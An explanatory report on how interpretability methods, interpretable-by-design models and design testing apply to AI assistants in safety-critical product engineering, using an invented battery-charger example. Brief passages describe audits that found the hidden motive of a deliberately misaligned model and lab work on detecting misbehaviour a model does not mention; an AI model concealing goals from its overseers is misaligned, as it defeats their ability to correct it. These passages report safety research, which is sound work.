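Suppose a consultant tells the bicycle firm that a feature labelled "older battery" caused the missing cut-off. Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for judging such claims, and note recent calls for the claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. The basic causal ideas they set out include necessity and sufficiency, and each suggests an experiment. If the feature was necessary for the error, switching it off should bring the cut-off back. If it was sufficient, switching it on in a prompt with a correct specification should make the cut-off disappear.

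The consultant should repeat both experiments with randomly chosen features of the same strength, because a large enough disturbance anywhere might change the diagram. A necessity test can also fail because a second cause may be enough by itself, the same problem that made single changes to the prompt unreliable. *J-Space* also requires that the same internal pattern play its role across different contexts, which here would mean showing the effect on other batteries and other missing limits. To make the claim falsifiable, the consultant could predict which of 20 new diagrams will lack a guard before anyone generates them. To check reproducibility, a colleague could train a second autoencoder and look for the same feature.

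Few published explanations pass all of these tests. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of Claude's plan for a rhyme and fed the edit back into the model, the rhyme changed only about half the time. This is good evidence that the plan influenced the poem, but not that the description was complete.

Barez and colleagues also list false confidence as a risk of the field. A reviewer who sees a tidy diagram of five features may check the design less carefully, even though the diagram leaves out most of the model's calculation.

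### Image and geometry models

Much early work on neurons used networks that recognise images. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) warned that studying these neurons one at a time can mislead, since several often fire together to represent one concept. Cammarata has since retrained one of these networks with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and data the same. The share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%.

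Researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders on networks that generate images rather than recognise them, and can strengthen a feature to see what it adds to the picture. A diffusion model builds a picture in steps, so an explanation has to specify the step as well as the feature. Many image generators also use attention to connect parts of the picture with words in the prompt, and software can display these connections as a heat map. A designer could use the map to see that "aerodynamic" mainly affected the front of a concept car, but not why the word produced that particular curve.

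The methods available for explaining generated geometry depend on how the software makes the shape. If a language model writes a CAD script or fills in a form with dimensions, all the methods for language models apply, and the ordinary program that builds the part needs no such explanation. Models that generate meshes directly have received much less attention, and somebody would have to name their internal features by looking at shapes.

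Generative models inside products raise the same problem. Yang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models in Condition and Structural Health Monitoring*, review models that detect faults in machines and structures from sensor data. They list interpretability among the main obstacles to using these models, and say engineers may still prefer conventional signal processing where interpretability is critical. A battery monitor, for example, could use a fixed temperature threshold that any technician can read.

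### Laboratories and their customers

AI laboratories have become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned from reverse-engineering whole models to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team used to aim mainly at decomposing models fully into understandable parts. It now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text and finding the root causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A design firm should therefore not expect a complete explanation of its assistant's workings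 any time soon.

Partial methods can still be worthwhile for a laboratory, which can run many attempts and has the weights, the training data and the specialists to check every lead. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that automated auditors found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in fewer than 3% without it, in both cases without access to the training data. A 15% success rate is of little use to a reviewer who has to approve a single diagram by a deadline.

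*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* describes an earlier version of the exercise with human teams. The team with only ordinary interface access failed to find the hidden goal. A firm that rents its model has the same limited access. It can ask the provider to investigate, but would largely have to trust the results. To use the methods itself, the firm would need a model with downloadable weights, which might be less capable. Any loss of capability would come from the choice of model, not from the explanation method.

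With such a model, the bicycle firm could reasonably start with a probe for temperature limits, if it generates enough diagrams to justify collecting the labelled examples. It could also try the natural language autoencoders that Anthropic has released for several open models, for ideas about which part of the prompt to change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) suggests using neurons instead of a probe, since they need no labelled examples. In that paper, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually less well than trained classifiers.

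| Method | Question it answers | Access needed | Cost | Use in AI laboratories | Readiness for a design team today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Do the activations contain this particular information? | Activations and labelled examples | Low once trained | Monitoring and audits | Usable for a recurring question if the firm runs the model |
| Sparse autoencoder | Which concepts seem to be active? | Activations and a trained autoencoder | High to train, moderate to use | Audits and research | Only with a specialist and a ready-made autoencoder |
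| Attribution graph | Which features led to this token? | Weights and a replacement model | High to build, then hours per prompt | Checking a specific explanation | Not ready for routine use |
| Neuron descriptions | What does this part of the model respond to and add? | Weights | No second network, but many neurons to sort through | Research | Experimental |
| Natural language autoencoder | What might the model be representing here? | Activations and a trained verbalizer | Very high to train, hundreds of tokens per activation | Audits before release | Useful for finding suspects on supported open models |

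## Whether an interpretable model must be a less capable one

Probes and autoencoders do not change a model's capability. A developer can also make a model interpretable by design, by constraining its structure or training so that people can follow its workings. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that people often assume this makes a model less capable. If they are right, a firm that requires an interpretable design assistant will get worse diagrams.

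### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that an interpretable model must be less capable is that people can follow only short descriptions, and capable behaviour on open-ended tasks, such as drafting whatever diagram an engineer asks for, has no short faithful description. On this view, a developer who accepts only models that people can follow must reject the most capable ones.

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, accept that an explanation has to be short, although a short one may still be hard to understand. Repetitive text can be long and still easy to follow, but they point out that it has a short equivalent. For example, a million repetitions of "01" can be replaced by the instruction to write "01" a million times.

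A team can understand a longer description than one reader can. Nobody knows every part of an airliner, but its engineers can look up how any part works because the parts have drawings and clear boundaries. A long description of a model could be useful in the same way if each piece made sense by itself. Ordinary training doesn't reliably produce such pieces, so some developers change the training to produce them.

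The conclusion also assumes that people need to follow the whole model, but an engineer who asks why one guard is missing wants only that omission explained.

### Why tables of data are different

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that the trade-off is largely a myth for data in tables, where each column already has a meaning, such as a person's age or a cell's temperature. One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant in Florida will be arrested again within two years. Three short rules based on age, sex and earlier offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool whose workings are secret and which may use more than 130 factors.

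Rudin argues that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, so at least one of them is likely to be simple. Madsen and colleagues cite later research showing that these sets of equally good models are large in practice. A bicycle firm that wants a battery monitor to stop charging based on temperature, voltage and current should therefore try a few fixed rules before it trains a neural network, because the rules may be just as accurate.

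This reasoning may not carry over to models that generate text or designs. A language model receives tokens, which mean little individually, and must infer from them that a sentence describes a safety limit. Its output is also far more varied than a yes or no. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰⁰ different texts of 500 tokens.

Rearrests are also hard for any model to predict, so a complex model has little room to improve on a simple one. By contrast, a diagram either contains the cut-off in requirement 17 or does not, and a more capable model may get this right more often. Many equally good language models probably exist too, but nobody has found one that a person can read in full.

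### Limits from information theory

Kolmogorov complexity measures how short a description of something can be by the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, while a random string has a complexity about equal to its length.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that imitates the model f. If g's shortest program is shorter than f's by more than a constant, the two functions must give different outputs for at least one input. Otherwise g's program would also compute f, and f would have a program shorter than its shortest one. But the theorem guarantees only one mismatch, which may be on an input that no user ever enters.

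Rao also calculates how large an approximate explanation might have to be. Suppose the model has d inputs between 0 and 1, its output changes no faster than a rate L, and the explanation may be wrong by at most δ. One can divide the range of each input into m steps and store one output for every combination, where

m ≥ L√d / (2δ)

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, two inputs require 64 stored values and ten inputs require about 1.1 trillion. This table always works, but it may be longer than necessary, since a model that averages its ten inputs can be described in one line. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that a capable model lacks a short description.

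Suzuki and Wang's theorem includes the model's performance. Leaving out some small terms, it states that

−log₂ Q(y|x) + length of explanation ≥ C(y|x)

Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives the correct output y for the prompt x. C(y|x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that turns x into y. The explanation has to be completely faithful, meaning a program could use it to compute the probability of every possible output for x.

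This is because anyone with the explanation could build a program for y. The explanation supplies the probabilities, and a code of about −log₂ Q(y|x) bits then picks y out of the possible outputs, because likely outputs can have short codes. The explanation and the code together can't be shorter than the shortest program for y.

Suppose the shortest program for turning the 40 battery requirements into the right diagram is 3,000 bits long. If a model gives that diagram a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a completely faithful explanation needs at least 2,000 bits, or about 290 characters at 7 bits each. If a better model gives it a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the explanation needs at least 2,800 bits, or 400 characters. For a task of a given complexity, better performance raises the minimum length of a completely faithful explanation.

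How much this matters depends on how complex real tasks are, and nobody can compute C(y|x) for them. Suzuki and Wang call it a hypothesis that no short program could do what large language models do. The minimum is also modest for short outputs, because a program can contain the output itself, so C(y|x) is at most the output's length plus a constant. For a one-page diagram, the theorem never requires much more than a page of explanation, although a real explanation might need far more. The theorem supports the premise that capable behaviour has no short faithful description, but it doesn't show that explanations have to be unreadably long.

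### One answer instead of a full description

If the cause was a truncated requirements list, one sentence is enough to tell the engineer so, however complex the model is. The engineer doesn't need the probability of every possible diagram. Rao argues that an explanation of how a model handles a limited range of inputs can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model and still be accurate for those inputs. Suzuki and Wang also recommend explaining only the behaviour that matters for the application, and want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

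This is a good reply to the claim that a capable model can't be explained at all. However, somebody still has to find the true answer among the plausible ones, and must search again for each new question. The safety assessor wants to know which kinds of requirement the assistant tends to drop, and that question may not have a short answer. Models that are interpretable by design are meant to make true answers easier to find, and developers can measure any capability lost as a result.

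### Forcing most weights to zero

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which each neuron usually connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI with most of these connections removed. After every training update, the software kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. It gradually kept fewer weights, until about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which made the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

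The researchers next looked for the part of the model that does a particular job. They wrote 20 simple tasks about Python code, each a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, software then removed as many nodes (neurons and similar small parts) as it could while the rest still did the task to a fixed standard. It removed a node by freezing it at its average value, so that it carried no information about the current prompt. The remaining nodes and connections are called a circuit.

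The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head, one unit of a layer's attention mechanism, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. Across all the tasks, circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damaged its performance on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

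Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The prediction was correct, and very long lists also caused mistakes in ordinary models of similar ability.

The researchers measured the trade-off by plotting prediction error against circuit size. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. A developer can therefore make a model both more capable and easier to interpret by paying for a larger one.

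Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an ordinary model of the same capability. Graphics processors are good at multiplying full tables of numbers but gain little from zeros scattered through them. Better software and training methods could reduce the gap, but the researchers doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of ordinary ones.

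They also had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. Qwen3-8B has hundreds of times as many. Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day, even though they had chosen circuits that looked simple. They admit that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small networks that translate activations between them, may avoid the loss of capability. In one experiment, switching the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translating that change into the ordinary model made the ordinary model much more likely to write the other mark. The ordinary model keeps its capability, but so far the experiments cover only two tasks with four-layer models.

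### Describing individual weights

A circuit explains one task, but the same weight may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on text similar to each model's training data. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "after a verb of speaking".

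For a description to pass the test, restoring the zeroed weight only where the description applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the description did not apply had to undo at most 25%. The description also had to cover no more than half of the text and hold up on ten samples that the language model had not seen.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable description |
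|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model of general text | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Between them, sparsity raised the share of nonzero weights with a reliable short description about sixfold. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had such a description. Still, at least 85% of the nonzero weights in every model did not. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12% to 31%, which doesn't match these results.

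### Letting only a few neurons respond

Developers can also keep all the weights but limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. For each token, only the 8 strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each layer could pass on a signal. A language model described 100 of the neurons and used the descriptions to predict when each would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Guessing would give 50%.

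To find the cost in capability, they trained 35 models with different widths and limits, and summarised the prediction error as

error ≈ 1.7 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

Cutting K, the number of neurons that may be active, from 64 to 8 raises the error by about 3%. Increasing M, the relative width of the layers, by a factor of about 2.3 brings the error back down. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that very sparse models may not have to perform worse.

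But that figure compares two sparse models. The ordinary model with the same error had only an eighth as many neurons per layer. The extra neurons also take computing power, because the software has to calculate every neuron's response before it can pick the strongest eight. This method takes much less computing power than removing weights, but nobody knows whether it would work as well in a model that can draft a specification.

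### Passing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates how strongly each concept on a named list is present, then computes its answer from those estimates. For example, a model that approves battery designs might first estimate whether a design has a temperature limit and short-circuit protection. An engineer can see which estimate led to a rejection and correct that estimate. The weakness is that anything missing from the list can't affect the answer.

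*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applies this idea to text. The developers report that, in their own tests, their models sorted text into categories as accurately as ordinary counterparts, including on datasets of more than 500,000 examples. This task is closer to Rudin's tables than to drafting a diagram, although the developers say the method can generate text too.

No list of named concepts covers everything a writer might need. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models that add an unlabelled channel next to the named concepts and are trained to keep concept information out of it. Other models learn a fixed vocabulary of internal codes without labels, but researchers have tested this approach only on relatively small language models.

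The largest attempt so far is Guide Labs' Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. It generates text by diffusion, filling in masked tokens in blocks of 64. Guide Labs first built software that labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts. A module between the model's last layer and its output splits each activation into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder.

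The score of each possible token is the exact sum of the contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. For example, a score of 5.0 for the token "guard" might consist of 2.1 from "temperature limits", 1.2 from "state diagrams", 1.1 from unnamed concepts and 0.6 from the remainder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, the module doesn't have to approximate the activation, because the model uses these parts to choose its next token.

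People still can't read much of the model. After its final training, concepts accounted for 89% of the size of the contributions, but that includes unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder so that everything had to pass through the concepts, but they kept it because the model lost too much capability without it.

The module also explains only the last step. The layers below it determine how active each concept is, and they are no easier to follow than those of any other model. If "temperature limits" contributed nothing to the battery diagram, the engineer would know that the concept was inactive but not why.

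### Steerling-8B compared with ordinary models

The best evidence on capability comes from pairs of smaller models that Madsen and colleagues trained with and without the concept module. They report that, for a given amount of computing power, the module reduces performance by a small amount that stays the same with scale. The module accounts for about 89% of the weights in a model with 10 million weights, but only 4% in Steerling-8B.

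Extending these results to much larger models is risky. For one pair, the fitted curves imply that unlimited computing power would reduce the ordinary model's error to 1.86 and the interpretable model's to 1.19, with a 90% interval of 0.49 to 1.59 for the second figure. The interpretable model's apparent advantage more likely arises because the oversized module held back the smallest models, which made later improvement look unusually fast.

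For the full-size model, Madsen and colleagues collected scores for models of similar size from other developers' reports. The table gives each model's average benchmark score, in percent, before and after it was fine-tuned to follow instructions. The two averages come from different sets of tests.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
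| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues describe Steerling-8B as within about 10% of the other models on average. That is roughly right before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning it is 26% below the other models' average. They emphasise that the other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), similarly refers to models trained on 2 to 7 times as much data.

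Llama 2 7B, trained on 2 trillion tokens, used only about 1.3 times as much computing power as Steerling-8B, estimated roughly by multiplying each model's number of weights by its training tokens. Steerling-8B has the higher average score, but only because of two maths tests. On the other five tests it averages 61.8, against 64.0 for Llama 2. Steerling-8B also had newer data than Llama 2, which dates from 2023, and a late training stage with extra maths.

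LLaDA 8B is closer in design because it also generates text by diffusion. It used about 1.7 times as much computing power and scored 10 points higher. Differences in data and training could explain much of that gap, so these comparisons can't isolate the concept module's effect on capability. The loss could be small, as the paired experiments suggest, or moderate.

Steerling-8B is particularly weak at programming, which matters for a tool that has to write CAD scripts. Before fine-tuning, it solved 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. OpenAI reported 67% for GPT-4 in 2023. The concept module is probably not the main reason for this weakness, since only about 100 billion of Steerling-8B's first 1.2 trillion training tokens were maths or code.

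### When understanding improved a model

Looking inside a model can also help improve it. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the filters of AlexNet, a well-known image-recognition network. The pictures showed that the first layer largely missed patterns of medium fineness and that its coarse sampling created false patterns in the next layer. Zeiler and Fergus switched to smaller filters and finer sampling, and the error rate of a single network fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

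In 2023 Darcet and colleagues found that large image transformers were storing intermediate results in the activations for unimportant background areas. When they gave the transformers a few extra tokens to hold this information, the transformers did better at tasks such as finding the outlines of objects.

Steerling-8B's concept module helped its developers fix a smaller problem. When they suppressed the concept "academic and commercial publishing" by subtracting it from the scores, unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They could see from the weights that the concept had been lowering these words' scores, so subtracting it raised them. They changed the method to lower only the scores of words that expressed the concept.

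Madsen and colleagues also trained the model to respond when somebody strengthens a concept. In a test run, this left its general benchmark scores almost unchanged. But strengthening a concept in the finished base model worked only about as well as prompting an earlier version for the concept.

Small interpretable models can also help researchers check the tools they use on larger ones. Korznikov and colleagues knew exactly what each neuron in their model added to the output, so they could test whether other methods recovered it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, transcoders scored 0.71 and sparse autoencoders 0.47. A laboratory could use such results to choose better tools for its most capable models without making those models sparse.

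These cases show that understanding a model can lead to a better one, but the changes fixed specific faults. None shows that an interpretable language model outperforms an ordinary one trained with the same data and computing power.

### What a firm loses by choosing a model it can inspect

A firm often loses much less capability from an interpretable design than from switching models. Suppose the bicycle firm tests three models on its own state diagrams. A leading rented model draws 92% of the guards correctly, the best model with downloadable weights draws 85%, and a small concept-based model draws 40%. An ordinary model with the same data and training compute as the concept-based one would draw 43%, so the interpretable design accounts for only 3 of the 52 percentage points the firm would lose by switching from the leading model to the concept-based one.

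In this invented example, the concept module lowers capability by 3 percentage points, but a firm that replaces the rented model with the concept-based one loses 52. The other 49 points come from the smaller model's size, data and training. A larger concept-based model might recover most of them, but nobody has built one.

The firm should therefore decide what it needs to inspect before it gives up so much capability. If it wants to read activations, any model with downloadable weights will do, and the loss in the example is 7 points. If it wants to search the training data, it can use OLMo 2 7B, an ordinary model with published data that scored well above Steerling-8B in Guide Labs' own comparison. Only a firm that needs an exact breakdown of each token into concepts has reason to choose Steerling-8B, and some of those concepts would still be unnamed.

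If the battery project has 50 guards, the rented model in the example misses 4 and the concept-based model misses 30. Even with a perfect explanation of every omission, an engineer using the concept-based model would have to add 26 more guards by hand than one using the rented model.

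## Testing the design instead of explaining the model

An engineer can find missing guards by comparing a diagram with its requirements, without knowing why the model left them out. So a firm that tests the design might avoid most of the trouble of explaining the model. If a bracket has to carry 200 kg, the firm can load it with 300 kg and see whether it bends. The result doesn't depend on whether an engineer or a language model drew the bracket.

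Testing the design works when the firm knows everything the bracket has to do, can afford the tests, and sells a bracket identical to the one it tested.

### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is certain why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials disproved the theory. Patients can die if a hospital chooses a less accurate diagnostic system because it is simpler, so London concludes that hospitals should judge a system by its measured accuracy and use it only for tasks on which it has been tested.

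London contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where experts know enough about loads and materials to explain why a bridge stands. The engineers are explaining the bridge, not the tool that drew it, so the contrast doesn't make explanations of the model more important in product design. A stress calculation that shows why a bracket holds 200 kg is just as valid if a language model chose the dimensions.

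One of London's examples also shows why relying on accuracy can be dangerous. A neural network rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. This matched the hospital records because doctors sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment saved them. A test against similar records would have confirmed the rating, but a hospital that used it to decide who could go home would have endangered patients with asthma. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and correct the effect of asthma. London replies that the network was right about outcomes under normal care, and that the error would lie in using it for a different decision. That is true, but somebody has to notice the difference, which an accuracy score alone would not have revealed.

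### Tests that would catch the missing cut-off

Models still leave a lot out of state diagrams. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on drawing diagrams from descriptions of 80 pieces of device software. At least 95% of the diagrams from the five large models, which included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had valid syntax, but they covered only 72% to 76% of the states in the reference diagrams and 56% to 69% of the transitions. Newer models may do better, and comparison with a single reference may count a sensible alternative as an omission. The models in the older test by Abdulkarim and colleagues were also more likely to miss elements than to add wrong ones.

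A test finds an omission only if it starts from what should be there. Many common tests start from the diagram instead:

| Test | Would it catch the missing cut-off? |
|---|---|
| Syntax check | No, the diagram follows the notation |
| Tests that exercise every transition in the diagram | No, there is no transition to exercise |
| Automatic search for dead ends and unreachable states | Only if nothing else leads to the Fault state |
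| Comparison with each of the 40 requirements | Yes, if the reviewer really looks for each one |
| Automatic check of a rule written for requirement 17 | Yes |
| Simulated reading of 46 °C sent to the finished controller | Yes, once the software exists |
| Heating a real battery to 46 °C | Yes, but late and at greater expense |

The automatic checks use model checking, in which software explores every state a system can reach. If a state breaks a rule, the software returns the steps that led to it, which *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) lists as one of the method's main advantages. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) uses the tool UPPAAL to check diagrams generated by a language model. Two of its rules suit almost any system: it must never get stuck, and it must be able to reach every state. The second rule would expose the omission in the battery diagram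 if overheating was supposed to be the only way into the Fault state, but if a broken sensor also leads there, the diagram passes both rules despite the omission.

To be sure of catching the omission, the engineer has to write a rule for requirement 17, such as:

A[] not (Charging and hot_for > 1)

Here A[] means "in every reachable situation", and hot_for is the number of seconds the cells have been above 45 °C. The engineer also has to show in the diagram how the cells can heat up. The software would then return a sequence in which the rider plugs in the charger, the cells reach 46 °C, two seconds pass and charging continues. The number of states grows exponentially as engineers add components, so the method suits a simple charger better than a whole car.

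Engineers can test the finished controller by connecting it to a computer that simulates the rest of the product. *Sensor-Level Fault Diagnosis for Automotive Software Validation Using Large Language Models* (2026) describes such tests for cars and notes that simple threshold checks detect a deviation but don't locate its source. The bicycle firm would learn that the battery keeps charging at 46 °C but would still have to trace the fault through the code to the diagram.

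The tests also need to be independent of the assistant. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) warns that one misread requirement can quickly spread through code, tests and documentation. If the software cut the list short before requirement 17 and the assistant wrote both the diagram and the tests from what remained, every test would pass. The coding assistant that Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues describe in *Generation and Verification* (2026), built for the car supplier AUMOVIO, lets developers run the checker themselves on any code. They warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect.

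A second model can still help if it isn't told what the diagram is supposed to contain. In *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026), one model described a formal specification in plain English without being given the original requirement. A second model then compared the description with the requirement. On specifications for short programs, the method scored 93.1%, averaging its accuracy on correct and faulty specifications. A single model given both the specification and the requirement scored 84.0%, or 88.9% with more detailed instructions. With stronger models as the judge, a variant of the method had almost no advantage over the single model with detailed instructions.

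The bicycle firm could use the same idea, although nobody in that study tried state diagrams. The missing temperature limit is easy to spot in a description such as "charging ends when the cells are full or the rider unplugs the charger".

### What tests miss

If nobody had written requirement 17, the diagram would have passed every comparison with the requirements. Amster and colleagues give the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies that specification, and software can prove that it does. All 182 faulty examples in one part of their collection passed formal verification.

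Engineers look for missing requirements through hazard analysis, in which they list what could go wrong and ask what would prevent it. Explaining the language model would rarely help, because the requirements are missing from the firm's own list.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. Zinovyeva and colleagues used automatic pattern checkers to compare generated functions with code that AUMOVIO had already shipped. In C, Qwen3-32B averaged 1.22 violations of the coding rules per function, and the company's engineers averaged 2.45. The model repeated safety checks in every function, which lowered its violation count, whereas engineers often left out a check that another part of the program already did. The lower count therefore doesn't show that the model's code was safer. The repeated checks also take up memory and make timing harder to analyse.

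Rare failures are difficult to find by testing. If a failure has probability p on each charge, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a timing fault disables the cut-off in 1 charge out of 10,000. A hundred tests would have a 99% chance of missing it, and the firm would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the firm has sold 20,000 bicycles and riders charge each one 150 times a year, the cut-off would be disabled during about 300 charges a year. Reading the code, or model checking with the timing included, would be a better way to look for this fault.

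Whether a chair looks right is a matter of taste, so no requirement can settle it. A studio can show several concepts to customers, but the ratings will depend on which customers it asks. Explaining the image model wouldn't settle it either, because the client judges the chair, not how the model produced it.

### How safety engineers rate their tools

Engineers relied on tools they couldn't explain long before language models. Few know in detail how a compiler turns their code into machine instructions. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 deals with this by rating each use of a tool. ISO (2018) limits the standard to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so a bicycle maker would probably use it only as a guide.

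The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry association, explains the rating. Tool impact is TI2 if a malfunction could put an error into a safety-related part or fail to detect one there, and TI1 if the firm can argue that this is impossible. Tool error detection is TD1 if the firm has high confidence that it will prevent or catch the error, TD2 if medium and TD3 if low. The two ratings determine the tool confidence level (TCL). A TI1 tool is always TCL1. For a TI2 tool, TD1 gives TCL1, TD2 gives TCL2 and TD3 gives TCL3.

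The battery assistant might get these ratings:

| Use of the assistant | Other checks | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Draws the charging diagram | Syntax check only | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
| Draws the charging diagram | A colleague checks most of the requirements | TI2, TD2: TCL2 |
| Draws the charging diagram | An engineer checks all 40 requirements and tests each on the finished battery | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |
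| Reviews a diagram that an engineer drew | None | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
| Draws a picture for a sales brochure | None | TI1: TCL1 |

At TCL1 the firm doesn't have to qualify the tool by providing further evidence that it is reliable. At TCL2 or TCL3 it can use records of earlier use, evidence about how the supplier developed the tool, or validation tests. The choice of method also depends on how dangerous a failure would be. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), engineers rate each hazard by its severity, how often people are exposed to it and how well they can control it. None of these steps requires anyone to explain why the tool produced a particular output.

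A hosted language model would be difficult to qualify because the provider may replace the version the firm validated, and engineers can prompt it in many ways. Checking every diagram is usually more practical, although it uses up some of the time the assistant saved. ZVEI also accepts running two code generators and comparing their results, because the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. This reasoning is weaker for two language models, which have probably learned from much of the same text and may omit the same guard.

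Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, propose similar criteria for language models in safety-critical engineering: how autonomously the model works, how much impact it has and how well people can observe its output. ISO is revising the part of ISO 26262 that covers tools, but the new edition was still a working draft in March 2026.

Aviation takes a similar approach. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a firm must qualify a tool under the guidance document DO-330 if it relies on the tool's output without fully verifying it by hand. For medical devices, *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) names IEC 62304 as the counterpart to the car and aviation standards. IEC 62304 requires stricter development and testing for software that could cause greater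 harm. ISO 13485 also requires manufacturers to validate the software they use in their quality systems, with effort in proportion to the risk.

### A model inside the product

The tool rating doesn't cover a model that runs in the finished product. For AI in vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 extends ISO 26262 with guidance on how to argue that such a model is safe.

For its riders' app, the bicycle firm can only test a sample of answers. If 3,000 test questions produce no dangerous answer, the firm can be 95% confident that the rate of dangerous answers is below about 1 in 1,000. At 50,000 questions a month, there could still be up to 50 dangerous answers a month. This estimate holds only if riders ask the same kinds of questions as the testers and the provider leaves the model unchanged.

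The firm can design the product so that less depends on the model. The app could take temperature limits from a fixed table, and the battery's own controller could stop charging regardless of what the app tells the rider. Engineers can then test the controller thoroughly, as they would in a product without AI.

Researchers make a similar distinction in medicine. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments and finds a compelling case against black-box systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

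### The EU Product Liability Directive

After an accident, an EU court will mainly ask how safe the product was. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules. Even a careful manufacturer is liable for a defective product, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

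A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A rider whose battery caught fire could therefore win a claim without finding out why the model omitted the cut-off.

Software counts as a product, and so does a digital manufacturing file, such as a CAD file that controls a 3D printer. A firm that sells a defective file may be liable if the printed part injures somebody. Mere information does not count as a product, so a state diagram probably doesn't either.

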